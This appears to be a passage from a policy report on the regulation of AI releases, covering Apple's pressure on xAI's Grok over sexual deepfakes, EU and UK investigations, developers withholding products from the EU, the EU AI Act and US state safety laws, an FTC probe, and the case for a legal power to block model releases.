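Apple could threaten to remove an app for iPhone users in many countries at once, which no single country could do. Three Democratic senators had publicly asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Apple didn't remove either app, but it told both developers that they were violating its rules and demanded content moderation plans. According to Apple's later letter to the senators, quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized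 deepfakes* (2026), the X app then "substantially resolved its violations" but the Grok app did not. Apple rejected that version of Grok, warned that it might remove the app, and approved a later version.

Apple probably deserves less credit than it gets in MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026), which calls it the instigator of the changes. Regulators were acting in the same weeks, and the account comes from Apple, which was answering senators who had accused it of doing too little. But the rejected update is good evidence that Apple obtained something xAI had not at first offered. The changes did not fully fix the problem. In April NBC News found far fewer sexualized images on X, but could still get Grok to make similar ones. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that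 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June.

The formal investigations have moved slowly, and Ofcom has not yet decided whether X broke the law over the images. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed its case to illegal content in October. It had found that some users could see pornography without proving their age, a flaw that had little to do with Grok and that X fixed as soon as Ofcom raised it.

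The Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act was also still open in early December. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that X misled people in January when it described its new restrictions, because users could still make the restricted images through Grok's own app and website. The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and any profits from the violations. Musk's AI company says that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. SpaceX put its Grok-related risks at more than €460 million in its share sale filing, according to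 Clubic.

### When a developer can threaten to leave

A developer that dislikes a regulator's terms may stay out of the market. Companies have done this repeatedly in the EU, though they have usually withheld only one product, for less than a year.

Google postponed the launch of its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023 after the Irish privacy regulator said it had received too little information, and launched it a month later with changes to its privacy notices and settings. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and brought the features to European iPhones the following spring. Meta withheld models that can interpret images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, but kept offering its text-only models there. Because Meta publishes its models' weights, it had to rely on a licence that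 forbade people and companies based in the EU from using them.

In Meta's dispute over training data, both sides gave something up. In June 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to pause a plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta then kept its AI assistant out of the EU, arguing that it would be second-rate without local data, and launched a limited version there in March 2025. Despite having withheld the assistant, Meta still had to change its plan before it began training on the posts that May. It improved its notices and the procedure for objecting, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's answers. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, the final terms "bore little resemblance to its original proposal".

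The Garante blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in Italy in early 2025, after the company maintained that European law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026.

A developer's threat to leave a market is credible if leaving would cost it less than complying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns a profit of $300 million a year in a market and that a regulator's condition would cost it $50 million a year. A threat to leave would not be credible, because leaving would cost six times as much as complying. It would be credible if the developer had to change its product worldwide, at a cost of $400 million. A threat to withhold a single feature that adds only $10 million in profit there would also be credible, even if the company would never give up the whole market. That is probably why withheld launches in the EU have mostly involved features and new products.

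In May 2023, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days, he said it had no plans to leave. A threat to leave the EU is hard to make because OpenAI's rivals would gladly serve its roughly 450 million people.

A developer is in a stronger position if officials badly want the product and can't get it elsewhere. European governments could do without Apple's writing tools for a few months, but the EU spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Withdrawing a product from a market doesn't cancel penalties for what a company has already done. If X switched Grok off in Europe, the Commission could still fine it for what happened in January.

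Not all of these delays show the effect of regulation, because a company that is short of computing power or hasn't finished translating a product may also find it convenient to blame EU rules.

### What AI laws let officials do about a release

Privacy and online safety laws apply to AI models only where particular harms are involved. Several newer laws cover the models themselves, but most give officials information rather than control over releases.

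| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Can officials stop a release under it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Document the model, assess and reduce severe risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | Yes, after finding a problem, but developers need no approval beforehand |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
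| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, and independent audits every year from 2028 | No |

The EU's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, under Article 93 of the AI Act, "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such a request is in effect a legal order, because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

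The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. This resembles how Anthropic got Fable 5 back, except that a published law sets out the steps and the EU's courts can review the decision. The Commission does not appear to have withdrawn a model so far. Its power covers only the EU market, so a developer could keep selling the model elsewhere.

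A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs, began to apply in December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether a new prohibition was the best answer to Grok when the EU had not finished enforcing its existing rules.

The American state laws work mainly through publicity, not fines. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation. A company with sales of $20 million a day takes in that much in 72 minutes, so the fine alone would rarely justify delaying an important model. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more, especially if it had recently sold shares.

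In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed that prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

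Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. An auditor can find that a company has ignored its framework, which readers of the framework usually can't. But a company could pass by following a lenient framework.

Reporting duties also apply only after an incident, so they can't prevent the first one. The reports can still help officials decide whether to use another power, and let other developers learn from the failure. State laws also face a political threat, because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 intended to curb state regulation of AI. The order can't repeal a state's law, but the federal government can challenge one in court.

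### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the same companies under an older kind of law, consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

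The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It doesn't license AI models, and a subpoena doesn't take one off the market. But if a company advertises a guardrail that doesn't work as described, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, much as Virginia does in its lawsuit over Grok. FTC settlements can also impose requirements on the product itself. In 2021, one required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition software it had developed with users' pictures.

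Anthropic acknowledged that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). No such change is public yet. The investigation could also discourage openness. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports on their models' failures, partly by choice, and their lawyers will advise them to publish less if each admission might become evidence against them.

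### Should the law let officials block a release?

Apart from the EU's power, the clearest attempts to control releases in 2026 relied on laws written for other purposes, such as export controls, or on requests under the US government's voluntary review process. Shortly before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a more formal system in a policy essay quoted by Rozenshtein. He wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a leading model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

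The main argument for such a law is that it would treat developers alike, so obeying it wouldn't drive customers to a rival, and competitors wouldn't need a private agreement that might break antitrust law. Developers would also know the standard before training a model. Chatham House objected to the US government's reversals over Mythos because unpredictability confuses markets and makes international cooperation on safety harder. Rozenshtein argued that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to supply meaningful standards and a defined process.

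Amodei has a commercial interest in this, because Anthropic already pays for extensive testing and would gain if less careful rivals had to do the same. But the power would apply to Anthropic too, and its model was the first that the US government took off the market.

The most straightforward objection is cost. Developers would have to pay for assessments and would earn nothing from a finished model while officials examined it. Customers, including cyber defenders, would also have to wait. A law that covered only a few models with severe and measurable risks would limit these costs and delays, but officials would need a reliable way to identify those models. OpenAI's difficulty in deciding whether Astra was "Critical" suggests that the boundary would often be disputed.

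Large firms might also shape the rules to suit themselves. They can afford compliance staff and have easier access to officials. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for example, commented on the draft federal review framework before smaller developers saw it. New York's revenue threshold spares small companies the expense of compliance, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on a model's tested abilities would fit the risk better, but it would burden some companies that can barely afford the tests.

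Foreign competition is a harder problem for regulators when model weights are published than when models are hosted. A country can require every company selling there to follow the same rules, wherever it is based, as the EU does, but it can't recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. If that model is nearly as capable as a domestic model that officials want to block, the block mostly hurts the domestic developer. This argument against blocking is weaker when the domestic model is well ahead, which is also when officials would have the most reason to act.

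A statute wouldn't guarantee good enforcement either. The GDPR applied equally to every company in 2023, yet the only penalty over ChatGPT's launch failed because the wrong regulator imposed it. In the same month that penalty failed, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

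Those protections are valuable, but they took years to work. Leading AI models now go out of date within months, so a developer that won its appeal after three years would be left with an obsolete model. A fair power to block releases would need a short time limit on each order and a court that could hear the case within days.
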